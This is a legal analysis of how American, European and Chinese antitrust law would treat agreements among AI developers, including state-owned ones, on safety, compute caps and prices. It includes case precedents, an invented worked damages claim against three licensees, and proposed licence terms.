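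Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The two requests are compatible, though Ferguson's suspicion is understandable. A company might want rules that bind everyone and, until they exist, permission to make a temporary agreement.

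The best argument for an exemption is that only a statute can stop private suits. An agency can promise not to sue, but it cannot make that promise on behalf of millions of subscribers. Because private plaintiffs can seek treble damages and defendants are jointly liable, a cautious lawyer may advise against even a useful agreement. Congress addressed a similar problem in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let competitors exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability but did not permit them to fix prices or divide markets. An AI exemption could likewise list the subjects developers may discuss and exclude prices and customers.

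The argument **for guidance** is that agencies can act faster than Congress and correct their mistakes more easily. This was the most common view among the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A letter could reassure developers that want to share test results or warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. It would not have stopped the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing, though a judge might find its reasoning persuasive.

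One expert worried that the view that existing law can already handle safety agreements could lead agencies, and perhaps courts, to excuse lost competition for the sake of safety. Doing so would arguably conflict with the engineers' case, and they might then do the same for other social goals. This expert preferred guidance to an exemption because guidance is less exposed to short-term politics than a statute and easier to withdraw once it is outdated.

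**The case for neither** is that genuine cooperation is already legal. Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Some of the Chamber's experts thought the rule of reason was enough, and one wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly instead. Another said that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), for example, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 new members to vote against plastic pipes, and won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of the manufacturers.

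The right legal approach depends on what the developers want to agree on. Joint testing and warnings about dangerous models need no exemption, and a prompt review letter would settle most doubts. An agreement to delay models or cap training restricts the competition that the Sherman Act protects, and guidance would leave the companies exposed to private suits. If the government wants such a restraint, it should impose the limit itself under a statute, so that each developer follows a public rule and doesn't need to agree with its rivals. Section 708 is a reasonable fallback when there is no time to legislate. A broad exemption is the worst choice because it would let the companies decide how much competition to give up and leave nobody in government responsible.

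An antitrust exemption limited to American companies would be of little use for a worldwide slowdown. Extending it to state-owned foreign developers would give up claims against companies that American officials cannot easily supervise. Conduct that Congress exempted could still be challenged under the competition laws of other countries where the developers sell.

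## State-owned and state-directed firms under European and Chinese competition law

Many of the obstacles in American courts don't arise when a competition authority in Europe or China brings the case. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, applies neither the FSIA nor the act of state doctrine and doesn't need to convince a jury. It could fine a state-owned developer that no customer could sue in New York. China's regulator has similar powers, but Chinese law gives the government more ways to excuse a cartel.

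The main European rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (Article 85 or 81 in older cases). It bans agreements between "undertakings" (roughly, businesses) that restrict competition in the EU and may affect trade between its member states. The treaty lists examples, including price fixing, market sharing and agreements to limit "technical development". The Commission could cite the last example against an agreement to cap training compute. The Sherman Act has no such list, so an American plaintiff has to argue that the cap is a kind of output restriction.

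The Commission bases its starting fine on a company's sales of the affected product in Europe. Suppose a licensee sells €500 million of model access there each year and joins a cartel for two years. If the Commission takes 20% of annual sales for each of those years, and adds another 20% of one year's sales to deter companies from joining cartels at all, the starting fine is €300 million (0.2 × 500 × 2 + 0.2 × 500). The final fine cannot exceed 10% of the company's worldwide turnover.

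Once the Commission has found an infringement, customers can sue in national courts and rely on its decision as proof. They recover their actual loss plus interest, not treble damages. A French company that overpaid by $400,000 a month could recover that sum in France. Companies that bought through a reseller can also sue, which *Illinois Brick* usually prevents in the US.

### Economic activity, not ownership

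In *Höfner v Macrotron* (1991), the European Court of Justice held that an "undertaking" under competition law is any entity engaged in an economic activity, regardless of its legal status or how it is financed. The definition included Germany's federal employment office, a public body that then had a legal monopoly on finding people jobs. The case arose when two recruitment consultants found a candidate for a company, which refused to pay them on the ground that the monopoly made their contract void.

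A state-owned developer that sells model access clearly meets this test, whether a ministry owns its shares directly or through holding companies. In the US, that difference can decide immunity after *Dole*. The holding companies may also be liable. Under *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), the Commission can presume that a parent controls a wholly owned subsidiary and fine both. If the parent holds only 51%, as in Humain's case, the Commission would have to prove that the parent actually influenced the subsidiary's conduct.

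EU competition law does not apply to the exercise of public powers. A German airline refused to pay the route charges of Eurocontrol, the international organisation for air traffic safety, and accused it of abusing a dominant position. The European Court of Justice held in *SAT Fluggesellschaft v Eurocontrol* (1994) that controlling air space is typically the work of a public authority, and that collecting the charges was part of that work. When an equipment maker later complained about Eurocontrol, the Commission took the view that the organisation's regulation and standard-setting were not "activities of an undertaking", and the company lost its final appeal in 2009. A body that licensed AI developers and set their safety standards would probably be outside the rules for the same reasons, even if it charged fees.

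Two developers owned by the same state might escape Article 101, which requires an agreement between separate undertakings, because companies under one controlling owner may count as a single undertaking. When a Chinese nuclear company joined a British power station project in 2016, the Commission found that the company was not independent of the central government body that holds the state's shares, and counted its revenue together with that of other Chinese state energy companies. Two developers under that body could argue that they cannot form a cartel with each other. The argument would not cover an agreement with a third, independent developer, and it could lead to a larger fine, because the cap of 10% of turnover would then be based on the whole group's turnover.

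### The aluminium sellers who claimed immunity

The closest European precedent for a cartel between private companies and several governments' trading arms is an aluminium arrangement that began in 1963. State trading bodies from the Soviet Union, and later from Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, agreed to sell aluminium to the West almost exclusively through a London metal trader. The trader passed it on to western producers, the eastern sellers' natural competitors. The producers divided the metal according to their shares of western European sales, and all paid the same price. They also agreed to melt it down before reselling it, to keep the original ingots from independent dealers.

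The state sellers gained a guaranteed outlet and bargained hard to keep it. According to a Canadian producer's note of a 1970 meeting, they threatened to do western companies as much damage as they could if there was no deal, including by getting aluminium traded on the London Metal Exchange. Some evidence suggests that competition from them could have lowered prices. A British producer estimated in 1971 that independent imports from Romania, of under 10,000 tonnes a year, had cut its prices by about 4%.

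The arrangement ended in 1976, and the European Commission condemned it in December 1984 in *Aluminium imports from eastern Europe* (1985). The Commission held that the five trading bodies were undertakings because they traded, and would be even if their own law did not separate them from the state. It said that sovereign immunity protects acts of government and that selling aluminium was purely commercial. This two-paragraph analysis reached a result similar to the American commercial activity exception.

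The western producers argued instead that their own governments had approved the arrangement. The European Commission accepted that the British government had supported it from 1965, but rejected the defence because the government had not ordered the companies to take part and had no legal power to do so. The German government had only tolerated the agreements and had expressly reserved its position on whether they were legal.

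The producers also said that governments would otherwise have restricted the imports themselves, to stop the eastern sellers from dumping aluminium at unfairly low prices. The Commission replied that companies may not pre-empt public measures by deciding for themselves how much competition there should be. Import quotas or duties would also have done less harm, since independent manufacturers could still have bought any metal that was imported. The Commission would reject the same argument from AI developers that privately capped training compute because they expected governments to do so.

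The decision has limits as a precedent because it came from the Commission rather than a court, and because the Commission imposed no fines, citing unexplained "special circumstances". But the Commission has since fined a state-owned foreign company for joining a cartel. In 2010 it fined eleven airlines about €799 million for fixing cargo surcharges, including €74.8 million for Singapore Airlines and its cargo arm, whose majority owner is Singapore's state investment company. A court annulled the 2010 decision over a flaw in its reasoning, and the Commission imposed nearly the same total again in 2017.

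### Agreements made outside Europe

The European Court of Justice long avoided the effects doctrine that American courts had adopted in *Alcoa*. In *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), usually called *Wood Pulp*, wood pulp producers in Finland, Canada and the United States had allegedly coordinated the prices they announced to European buyers each quarter. They argued that the Commission was regulating conduct abroad merely because it had economic consequences in Europe. The court distinguished between forming an agreement and implementing it, and held that jurisdiction depends on where the companies implement it, since otherwise they could escape the law by meeting somewhere else. The producers had implemented theirs in Europe by selling there at coordinated prices, and it made no difference whether they had a branch or an agent there.

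The same reasoning should cover a licensee that charges European customers an agreed price for model access, wherever its servers are. It would not matter whether model access is a good or a service, though that distinction might complicate the import question under the FTAIA.

But the Commission still has to prove the agreement. In 1993 the European Court of Justice annulled most of the findings against the pulp producers because the structure of the market could explain why their prices had moved together. Developers with published price lists would make the same argument. In 1988 the Court annulled the decision against the American producers' export association because the association had played no separate part in carrying out the price agreements. An association of licensees that only circulated recommended prices might escape liability on the same ground, though its members would not.

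The first ground of jurisdiction, implementation, is a poor fit for agreements to withhold something from Europe. The second, qualified effects, covers conduct abroad if its effect in the EU is foreseeable, immediate and substantial. The Court of Justice first confirmed it in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017). Intel had given the Chinese computer maker Lenovo rebates for buying its processors, and had paid it to delay laptops that used a rival's chips. According to Inside Global Tech's *The European Court of Justice's Judgment in Intel* (2017), Intel made and sold the processors outside Europe, for computers that Lenovo built in China. Intel argued that the effect on Europe was negligible.

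The Court rejected that argument. An effect is foreseeable if it is probable, and judges must look at a company's strategy as a whole (Bird & Bird, *CJEU mandates effects-based assessment of loyalty rebates under Article 102 TFEU*). An agreement can therefore come within EU law if it belongs to a larger anticompetitive plan, even if it is "relatively removed" from Europe (Competition Bulletin, 2017). A small licensee could not escape EU law by arguing that its own participation in a worldwide cap hardly affected Europeans.

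The courts later annulled the original fine of €1.06 billion because the Commission had not properly shown that the rebates harmed competition. In 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for the paid delays alone. The General Court, the EU's lower court, cut this fine to about €237 million in December 2025. An agreement among AI developers to hold back finished models would resemble the paid delays, except that it would be between competitors rather than between a supplier and its customer.

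**A cap on training compute** would still have to meet the requirement that effects be "immediate", which is hard to show because nobody can be sure what the bigger model would have been like. The claim has better prospects than in the Ninth Circuit, because the EU test accepts probable effects. A 2021 Commission decision is also a good precedent for finding such a cap illegal. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid, and the Commission treated this as a restriction of technical development, though they had not fixed prices.

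Developers could ask to be excused under Article 101(3), which exempts agreements that meet four conditions:

- they improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress;
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit;
- the restrictions are indispensable to achieving it;
- they do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

This gives safety arguments more room than the American engineers' case does, because a safer product can count as a benefit. Joint testing of dangerous capabilities could well qualify, but a private cap on compute would probably fail the third condition. The aluminium producers failed it partly because they could have asked public authorities for protection, and AI developers can similarly ask governments to impose a cap by law.

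### When a government's order is a defence

The European version of foreign sovereign compulsion developed mainly in cases about the EU's own member states. In 1989 the British bookmaker Ladbroke complained about the companies that held exclusive rights under French law to run betting on horse races. In *Commission and French Republic v Ladbroke Racing Ltd* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the competition rules apply only to what companies do on their own initiative. Companies are not responsible if national law requires anticompetitive conduct or leaves no room for competition, but if the law leaves some room, they are responsible for any further restrictions they choose to add.

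The Court worked out the consequences in a case about Italian matches. A royal decree of 1923 had created a consortium of match makers with a monopoly on the Italian market. The finance ministry set the price of matches, and a committee divided production among the members. After a German manufacturer complained that it was struggling to sell matches in Italy, the Italian competition authority found in 2000 that the consortium had broken EU law. The European Court of Justice's *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003) set out what an authority must do:

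| What national law did | Past conduct | Conduct after the authority's decision is final |
|---|---|---|
| Required the restriction | No penalty | Penalties possible, because the authority must set the law aside |
| Encouraged it or made it easier | Penalties possible, but the law is a mitigating factor | Penalties possible |

The judges left it to the Italian court to decide which row applied, but they doubted that Italian law had eliminated all competition. A fixed price does not stop companies from competing in other ways. The law did not say how to divide production, and manufacturers' representatives held four of the five seats on the committee, so they could outvote the only official. The companies had also traded quotas among themselves, which the law did not provide for.

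The European Court of Justice asked how much room the law left firms to make their own decisions, as Judge Wesley did in his dissent. The vitamin C manufacturers would have found it much harder to defend themselves under this approach than in New York. Under the same test, AI developers could not use a state-mandated minimum price to defend an agreement to charge more than that minimum.

A company that received only spoken instructions can still use the defence, but it needs strong evidence. French importers of Japanese cars said their government had made them limit their sales to a fixed share of the market. In *Asia Motor France v Commission* (1996), the EU's lower court held that, without a binding rule, officials must have applied "irresistible pressures", such as threats of measures that would cause the companies substantial losses. A Chinese official's phone call could meet that standard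 if the developer could prove that the official had made such a threat.

Approval by a regulator is a much weaker defence than an order. Deutsche Telekom, then partly state-owned, charged competitors so much for access to its network that they could not match its retail prices. The German telecoms regulator had approved its charges, but the Court of Justice upheld a fine in 2010 because the company could have applied to change them.

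Foreign governments' orders are harder to deal with, because the Commission cannot set aside a Chinese or Saudi decree the way an Italian authority can set aside an Italian law. The American pulp producers argued that the Webb-Pomerene Act let them form an export cartel and that Europe should respect American policy. The Court replied that the Act permitted such cartels but did not require them, so the producers could obey both American and European law. It declined to decide whether Europe would have had to refrain from applying its law if the two had truly conflicted. The American government had raised no objection when the Commission consulted it.

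A developer that obeyed a binding foreign order would have a strong claim to lenient treatment, since it had no more choice than a match manufacturer bound by Italian law. A complete defence is less certain, at least for prices charged in Europe. If every foreign decree excused the companies that followed it, any government could legalise a cartel against European customers, and the Commission could not end it. The Commission could instead find an infringement but impose no fine, as it did for aluminium. If the foreign government had only encouraged the cartel, a reduced fine is more likely. In the cargo case, the Commission cut the airlines' fines by 15% because the regulation of their industry had encouraged them to coordinate.

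### Gazprom

The Commission's longest confrontation with a foreign state-controlled company shows how a government can interfere with a case, although it concerned abuse of a dominant position under Article 102 rather than a cartel. Officials searched the offices of Gazprom's European subsidiaries and customers in 2011, and the Commission opened formal proceedings on 4 September 2012. Gazprom, just over half owned by the Russian state, replied that it was a strategic organisation under government control, performing public functions under Russian law.

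A week later President Putin signed a decree requiring strategic companies to get the government's permission before giving information to foreign authorities, changing contracts with foreign customers or selling assets abroad. The government had to refuse if the step would harm Russia's economic interests. The decree could deprive the Commission of evidence and make it illegal in Russia for Gazprom to carry out any remedy the Commission chose, but it did not order Gazprom to overcharge anyone.

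The Commission went ahead. It already had documents from its searches, and it could question Gazprom's customers. In April 2015 it sent Gazprom a statement of objections, its formal list of charges:

1. Gazprom had divided markets in eight countries. Its contracts restricted where buyers could use or resell the gas, with terms that included export bans, according to The Sofia Globe's *EC obliges Gazprom to enable free flow of gas at competitive prices* (2018).
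2. It had charged unfair prices in five of those countries.
3. It had made supplies to Bulgaria and Poland depend on concessions over pipelines.

The Commission and Gazprom settled in May 2018. Gazprom promised to remove the resale restrictions, to help gas reach isolated markets such as the Baltic states, and to let customers demand prices in line with those in western Europe, with disputes going to arbitration. It paid no fine. The promises were binding for eight years, and Gazprom could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission ends long-running investigation by accepting Gazprom commitments* (2018). Gazprom said it was "satisfied" (TASS's *EC, Gazprom reach amicable settlement to close antimonopoly probe without fines*). The Russian government presumably was too, since its decree let it veto changes to the contracts.

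Poland's gas company PGNiG, which was also state-run, had asked for financial penalties against Gazprom, according to Natural Gas World's *EC Approves Gazprom Anti-Trust Solution*. In February 2022 the General Court rejected PGNiG's challenge to the settlement but ruled for it in a second case, about its complaint that Gazprom was abusing its position in Poland. The Commission had dismissed that complaint in 2019, partly because an agreement between the Polish and Russian governments might have dictated Gazprom's conduct over the Yamal pipeline. The General Court held that the Commission should have given PGNiG a chance to respond to this point first. It also found a clear error in how the Commission had used a Polish regulator's decision about the pipeline, as World Pipelines' *PGNiG wins case concerning Gazprom's abusive market behaviour* reports.

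Critics were right that the settlement was lenient. Settlements of this kind do not include a finding of infringement, which would have helped customers claim damages. But a fine would have required years of litigation, and the promises changed the contracts sooner. The Commission would also have had trouble collecting a fine if Gazprom had moved its European assets out of reach.

Gazprom's commitments to the Commission on fair gas sales were weak because they depended on a state that could change its mind. In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom stopped supplying Poland and Bulgaria because they refused to pay in roubles, and the commitments could not help customers who got no gas. A state-backed AI developer could withdraw from Europe even more quickly by cutting off access to its servers. A fine or damages claim that the Commission or a court could enforce against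 assets in Europe might therefore be worth more than a promise about future conduct.

The Commission also chooses its cases. It can decline a complaint because other matters deserve its resources, as it did with PGNiG's, and the complainant can then only challenge the reasons or sue in a national court. The AI investigations it opened in December 2025 concerned single companies, not agreements among developers. One was about Meta's terms for rival chatbots on WhatsApp, and the other was about Google's use of publishers' content in its AI products.

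### China's Anti-Monopoly Law

China's Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in 2008, and the legislature strengthened it in 2022. Article 2 covers conduct abroad that eliminates or restricts competition in the Chinese market. It does not contain the words "direct" or "immediate", so on paper it reaches further than the American or European test. The State Administration for Market Regulation can fine a company between 1% and 10% of its previous year's sales, and two to five times as much in especially serious cases.

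China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit the development of new technology or products. An agreement to cap training compute worldwide would fall under this ban if it slowed the development of models available in China. Leading American developers do not officially offer their models in mainland China, so an agreement among them alone might have little effect there. The effect would be much clearer if the agreement also bound a Chinese developer.

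Article 8 deals with industries that the state-owned economy controls and that are vital to the national economy or national security. The state protects the lawful business of companies in these industries and supervises their prices, while the companies must not use their position to harm consumers. Some Chinese state-owned companies have read this as an exemption. The text doesn't support them, since it protects only lawful business, and the authorities have applied the law to state-owned companies several times:

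- In 2011 the authorities investigated China Telecom and China Unicom for overcharging competitors for internet access. The companies promised to change, and paid no fine.
- In a cartel case announced in 2014, more than twenty insurers in Zhejiang province had agreed on discounts and commissions for car insurance. The fines came to about 110 million yuan. The local branch of PICC, a state-owned insurer, paid nothing because it had been the first to report the cartel.
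- In 2022 the regulator fined CNKI, an academic database under the control of a state nuclear company, 87.6 million yuan for unfair prices and exclusive contracts.

These penalties are small next to the 6.1 billion yuan that the American chip designer Qualcomm paid in 2015. Qualcomm's sales in China were far larger, so the comparison does not prove bias. None of the three state-owned examples involved a company carrying out a central government policy, which is the situation that would matter most for AI.

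Chinese law is less lenient than European law, at least formally, toward companies that collude on government orders. It forbids officials to abuse their powers by forcing companies into anticompetitive agreements. Under the regulator's rules, a company that proves it was forced may get a lighter penalty, whereas European law can spare a company any penalty for conduct its government required. The regulator can only recommend that a higher authority correct the officials responsible, so it is unlikely to restrain the central government.

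The central government can also avoid the conflict by making the agreement lawful. The law exempts agreements that improve technology, serve the public interest or protect legitimate interests in foreign trade, and it lets the State Council, China's cabinet, add further grounds. An export cartel may not need the foreign-trade exemption, because a price charged only to foreigners does not restrict competition inside China. American and European customers of such a cartel would have to rely on their own laws.

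The regulator does not always accept industrial policy as an excuse. Chinese makers of polysilicon, the raw material for solar panels, were planning to reduce excess capacity while the government was campaigning against price wars. In January 2026 the regulator called in the leading producers and their trade association and warned them not to agree on output, capacity use or prices. AI developers that treated its September 2026 warning against low prices as permission to fix prices would risk the same response.

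China's competition regulator can also serve the country's trade policy when it investigates foreign technology companies. It announced an investigation of Google in February 2025, just as new American tariffs took effect, and reportedly dropped it in September. That month, during trade talks in Madrid, the regulator said a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia had violated the law and conditions attached to an earlier acquisition. In November the White House announced that China would end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade deal. The complaints may have had merit, but the timing suggests that diplomacy could decide whether a case against American AI developers went ahead, much as it ended the American prosecution of Halkbank.

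## A worked claim against three licensees, and licence terms that would change the result

In this invented example, three AI developers hold licences under an international regime and sell model access to American businesses for $10 per million tokens. They meet in Geneva and agree to charge $12. Over the next year, their direct customers in the United States buy 400 million units of a million tokens each at the new price.

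| Licensee | Government's role | Units sold to US customers | Overcharge at $2 a unit | Trebled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A foreign state directly owns 70% | 150 million | $300 million | $900 million |
| B | Private; another foreign state holds 8% and has ordered B in writing to coordinate prices with other licensees | 100 million | $200 million | $600 million |
| C | American; the US government holds 5% | 150 million | $300 million | $900 million |
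| Total | | 400 million | $800 million | $2.4 billion |

C says the increase had official approval because a condition in its US licence required it to avoid disorderly pricing. The customers sue all three developers in a federal court in New York.

### How the court would probably rule

| Defence | Raised by | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The Sherman Act does not cover the conduct | A and B | Fails. Both charged the agreed price to customers in the United States. |
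| Sovereign immunity | A | Fails. Direct majority ownership makes A an instrumentality of the state, but selling model access is commercial. |
| Sovereign immunity | B | Fails. An 8% stake is far too small, and a private company under orders is not an organ of the state. |
| Act of state | A and B | Fails in New York. The customers do not ask the court to treat any official act as invalid. |
| Foreign sovereign compulsion | B | Uncertain. The order is in writing, but B must prove severe penalties for disobeying it, and B collected the price in the United States. |
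| Comity | B | Probably succeeds in New York, since the order required B to coordinate prices. |
| Federal ownership or approval | C | Fails. A 5% stake does not make C part of the government, and no statute authorised a price agreement. |

B would have a weaker comity defence in Chicago, where the vitamin C ruling is not binding. If the judge there rejected that defence, B would have to persuade a jury that it had no real choice.

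A gains little from its state ownership except a trial without a jury. A judge would decide the claim against A while a jury decided the claim against C, and the judge and jury might disagree about whether the Geneva meeting produced an agreement.

### From an $800 million overcharge to a $2.4 billion judgment

The overcharge is the $2 increase multiplied by 400 million units, or $800 million. Trebling makes it $2.4 billion. This assumes that the price would have stayed at $10 without the cartel, which the defendants would dispute. If their economist persuaded the jury that more expensive electricity would have raised the price to $11 anyway, the overcharge would be $400 million and the trebled damages $1.2 billion. The calculation also leaves out the loss to customers who bought less access because of the higher price, which is much harder to prove.

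Each member of the cartel owes the whole $2.4 billion, though the customers can collect it only once. C would owe that sum even if A paid nothing and the court dismissed B from the case. C's own sales produced only $300 million of the overcharge, so it could pay eight times that amount.

C could not recover any of this from the others. The rule comes from *Texas Industries, Inc. v. Radcliff Materials, Inc.* (1981), a U.S. Supreme Court case about ready-mix concrete in the New Orleans area. A construction company had sued one supplier for conspiring with firms it did not name. During the case, the supplier learned which three firms the company suspected and tried to make them pay a share of any damages. A plaintiff may choose to sue only one conspirator, as a lawyer in the case told the Court.

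Businesses that supported the supplier said it was fairer for all the wrongdoers to pay. They added that a company facing the whole bill would have a reason to give evidence against the others if it could make them pay a share. Opponents replied that a small chance of owing everything deters cartels better than a larger chance of owing a share. The Court held unanimously that only Congress could create a right to contribution, and it did not choose between these arguments.

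C might argue that it should not have to pay for the overcharge on B's sales, because the court had excused B's conduct. If the court agreed, the overcharge would fall to $600 million and the judgment to $1.8 billion. Courts have divided over the similar question of whether a cartel must compensate people who bought at inflated prices from companies outside it. C's argument is weaker than an ordinary cartel member's, because C had itself agreed with B on the price B charged.

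The court subtracts **settlements** after it trebles the damages. Suppose B pays $100 million to settle before the judge rules on comity. The remaining defendants then owe $2.3 billion ($2.4 billion minus $100 million). If the court subtracted the settlement first, they would owe $2.1 billion (3 × $700 million). The judge in the vitamin C case evidently trebled first, since the opposite order would have left about $62 million, less than half of the actual judgment.

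This puts pressure on whoever settles last. If A and B settled for a total of $150 million, C would still owe $2.25 billion. In *Prepared Statement of Harry M. Reasoner*, Reasoner (2005) told a commission that Congress had set up to review antitrust law about the long scholarly and congressional debate over joint liability. In 2007 the commission recommended subtracting from the claim either the settlement or the settling company's share of the liability, whichever was larger. B's share by sales is a quarter of the trebled total, so its $100 million settlement would have reduced the claim by $600 million. Congress has not adopted the proposal.

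C has one way to limit its liability. Under a 2004 statute, the first company to report a cartel to the Justice Department owes only the actual damages from its own sales, provided it also helps the victims with their lawsuit. C would pay $300 million, and the other members would owe the remaining $2.1 billion. This usually works well for customers, because the informer's evidence helps them win against the rest. It would work badly here if B had a good defence and A had few assets in the United States, because the customers would have lost most of their claim against the only defendant they were likely to collect from.

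### Customers who bought through someone else

All 400 million units in the example went to direct customers. Suppose one of those customers, a software company, bought 10 million units and built them into a product. It paid $20 million too much and recovered $15 million of that by raising its own prices. It can still claim $60 million after trebling, because *Hanover Shoe v. United Shoe Machinery* (1968) generally stops a cartel from arguing that its customer passed the overcharge on. Under *Illinois Brick*, the software company's own customers cannot recover damages under federal law, although they bore three quarters of the overcharge.

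The software company's customers may do better under state law. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that states may let indirect buyers sue, and more than half of the states do. C could therefore have to pay for the same $15 million twice, once to the software company and once to its customers. If the customers had instead bought from a reseller that C owned or controlled, they could probably sue under federal law as though they had bought from C.

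The limit matters most if developers sell mainly through independent cloud platforms. The platforms would hold the federal claims, but they might not want to sue the developers whose models they depend on.

### Is trebling a punishment?

Suppose the customers also sue the ministry that owns A's shares, because it told A to go to Geneva. Under the FSIA, a foreign state cannot owe punitive damages, but its agencies and instrumentalities can. A is an instrumentality, so it owes the full $2.4 billion. If trebling counts as punitive, the ministry owes at most $800 million.

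Supreme Court opinions support both sides. In *Texas Industries*, the Court wrote that treble damages reveal "an intent to punish past, and to deter future, unlawful conduct". In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), it called the same provision essentially remedial. In 2003, it said that treble-damages statutes fall at different points between compensation and punishment.

A judge would have good reason to hold that at least part of the trebling is a penalty and to limit the ministry's liability. Trebling can be defended as compensation because antitrust plaintiffs rarely receive interest for the years before judgment, and because the customers have to find the cartel and risk losing the case. But interest explains only part of the trebling. At 5% a year, $800 million grows to about $1.18 billion over eight years (800 × 1.05⁸), which is less than half of the trebled sum.

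A federal judge in Missouri has already trebled damages against a foreign state. Missouri sued China, its Communist Party and seven other public bodies in April 2020. An appeals court allowed only one claim to proceed, and Missouri then argued that the defendants had monopolised masks and other protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The defendants did not appear. In *Missouri v PRC* (2025), Judge Stephen Limbaugh held that China was a "person" under the Sherman Act, although the judge in the first OPEC case had ruled that foreign states were not. He found damages of $8.16 billion, nearly all of it tax revenue that Missouri had lost or would lose by 2051, and trebled them to $24.49 billion.

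Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit* points out that the judge never considered whether the FSIA allowed him to treble damages against China itself. It also criticises him for treating nine separate bodies as one and for accepting a damages estimate that it calls fanciful. Because no defendant appeared, nobody made these arguments, and the judgment is a weak precedent on all of them. It is also a warning to A, because the judge held that the absent defendants had given up any defences they might have raised.

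### Collecting from A

A judgment against A would be easier to collect than one against its government. The FSIA protects a state's property from seizure more strongly than it protects the state from being sued. To seize a ministry's property in the United States, the customers would normally have to show that the ministry used it there for the commercial activity behind the claim. If an instrumentality does business in the United States, the customers could seize any of its property in the country, whether or not that property was connected to the cartel.

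Suppose A has $50 million in American bank accounts and $200 million of servers in a Virginia data centre. The customers could take both, but first they must send A the judgment, wait a "reasonable period" and get a court's permission. Before the judgment, they generally cannot freeze A's property unless A has explicitly agreed to it. A could therefore move the $50 million home during the case, leaving only the servers.

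The customers could not collect the shortfall from A's affiliates. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) explains that American courts generally treat a state and its companies as separate owners, so a creditor of one cannot take the property of another. If a separate subsidiary owned the Virginia servers, the customers would have to seize A's shares in that subsidiary. They could seize the servers themselves only if the subsidiary had joined the cartel or the court agreed to disregard its separate legal status.

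Most of A's assets would be in its own country, where a court might well refuse to enforce an American award of treble damages. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 forbids British courts to enforce such awards at all, and lets some companies that have paid multiple damages abroad sue in Britain to recover the excess. If A were a British company that qualified and had paid $900 million, it could try to recover $600 million from the customers that won the case.

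**Retaliation** could cost the customers more than they collect. China does not recognise the Missouri judgment (Fortune, 2025) and threatened "reciprocal countermeasures" (High Plains Journal, *Missouri threatens to seize Chinese-owned farmland after $24 billion judgment*). The Wuhan city government and two scientific institutions then sued Missouri and three of its current and former attorneys general for damaging their reputations. A Wuhan court formally accepted the case in November 2026. The plaintiffs reportedly want 356.44 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, which is more than twice the American judgment (The Straits Times, *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri*, 2026).

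Experts quoted by Salina Post (2025) thought the Chinese suit made Missouri even less likely to collect and might put American assets abroad at risk. A Chinese judgment would also be hard to collect. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit*, Chinese law generally protects a foreign state's property unless the property is in China, in commercial use and connected to the case.

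Private customers have no such protection. A's government could retaliate by investigating the businesses that sued or shutting them out of public contracts. A company with large sales in A's home country might decide not to sue over a loss of a few million dollars. The threat would be less effective against a class action, in which one small customer can sue on behalf of all the affected customers.

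### Four terms that states could put in a licence

States that created a licensing regime could deal with many of these problems in advance by making a licence conditional on four terms.

1. **A waiver of immunity.** The licensee, and any state that owns it, would give up immunity from suit and from seizure of property. These are separate protections under the FSIA, so the waiver should name both. It should also name seizure before judgment, or A could still empty its bank accounts during the case. Simply joining the treaty would not be enough. In *Argentine Republic v. Amerada Hess* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a state does not waive immunity by signing an agreement that does not mention a waiver. Once a state has given one, the FSIA does not let it withdraw the waiver except as the waiver's own terms allow.

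2. **An agent for service.** Each licensee would appoint somebody in every member country to accept court papers. In the Missouri case, China refused to deliver the papers, as the treaty on service allows it to do if it considers its sovereignty at risk. Service on the last defendants came through diplomatic channels in October 2021, nearly 18 months after the suit began. The court let Missouri serve three others by email. Transnational Litigation Blog argues that this was invalid and could undo the judgment against them. With an agent in New York, serving A or B would take about a day.

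3. **Publication of every order.** A government that orders a licensee to do anything about prices, capacity, customers or release dates, or asks it to, would have to publish the text within a short time, perhaps a week. A licensee could not rely on an unpublished order in court. This would largely prevent a ministry from supplying an excuse after somebody sues. It would also let other governments object before customers had paid the higher price for long.

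4. **A ban on price and output agreements.** Licensees could not agree with each other on prices, output or customers. The ban would need an exception for limits that the licensing body itself had adopted and published, such as a cap on training compute. Otherwise it might forbid the safety measures that the regime was created to enforce.

The first two terms mainly affect A, while the third and fourth affect B. B has no immunity, so a waiver would not affect it. B's best defence is comity, which protects the interests of B's government, so the promise has to come from that government. It could agree in the treaty not to order price agreements or ask foreign courts to excuse them.

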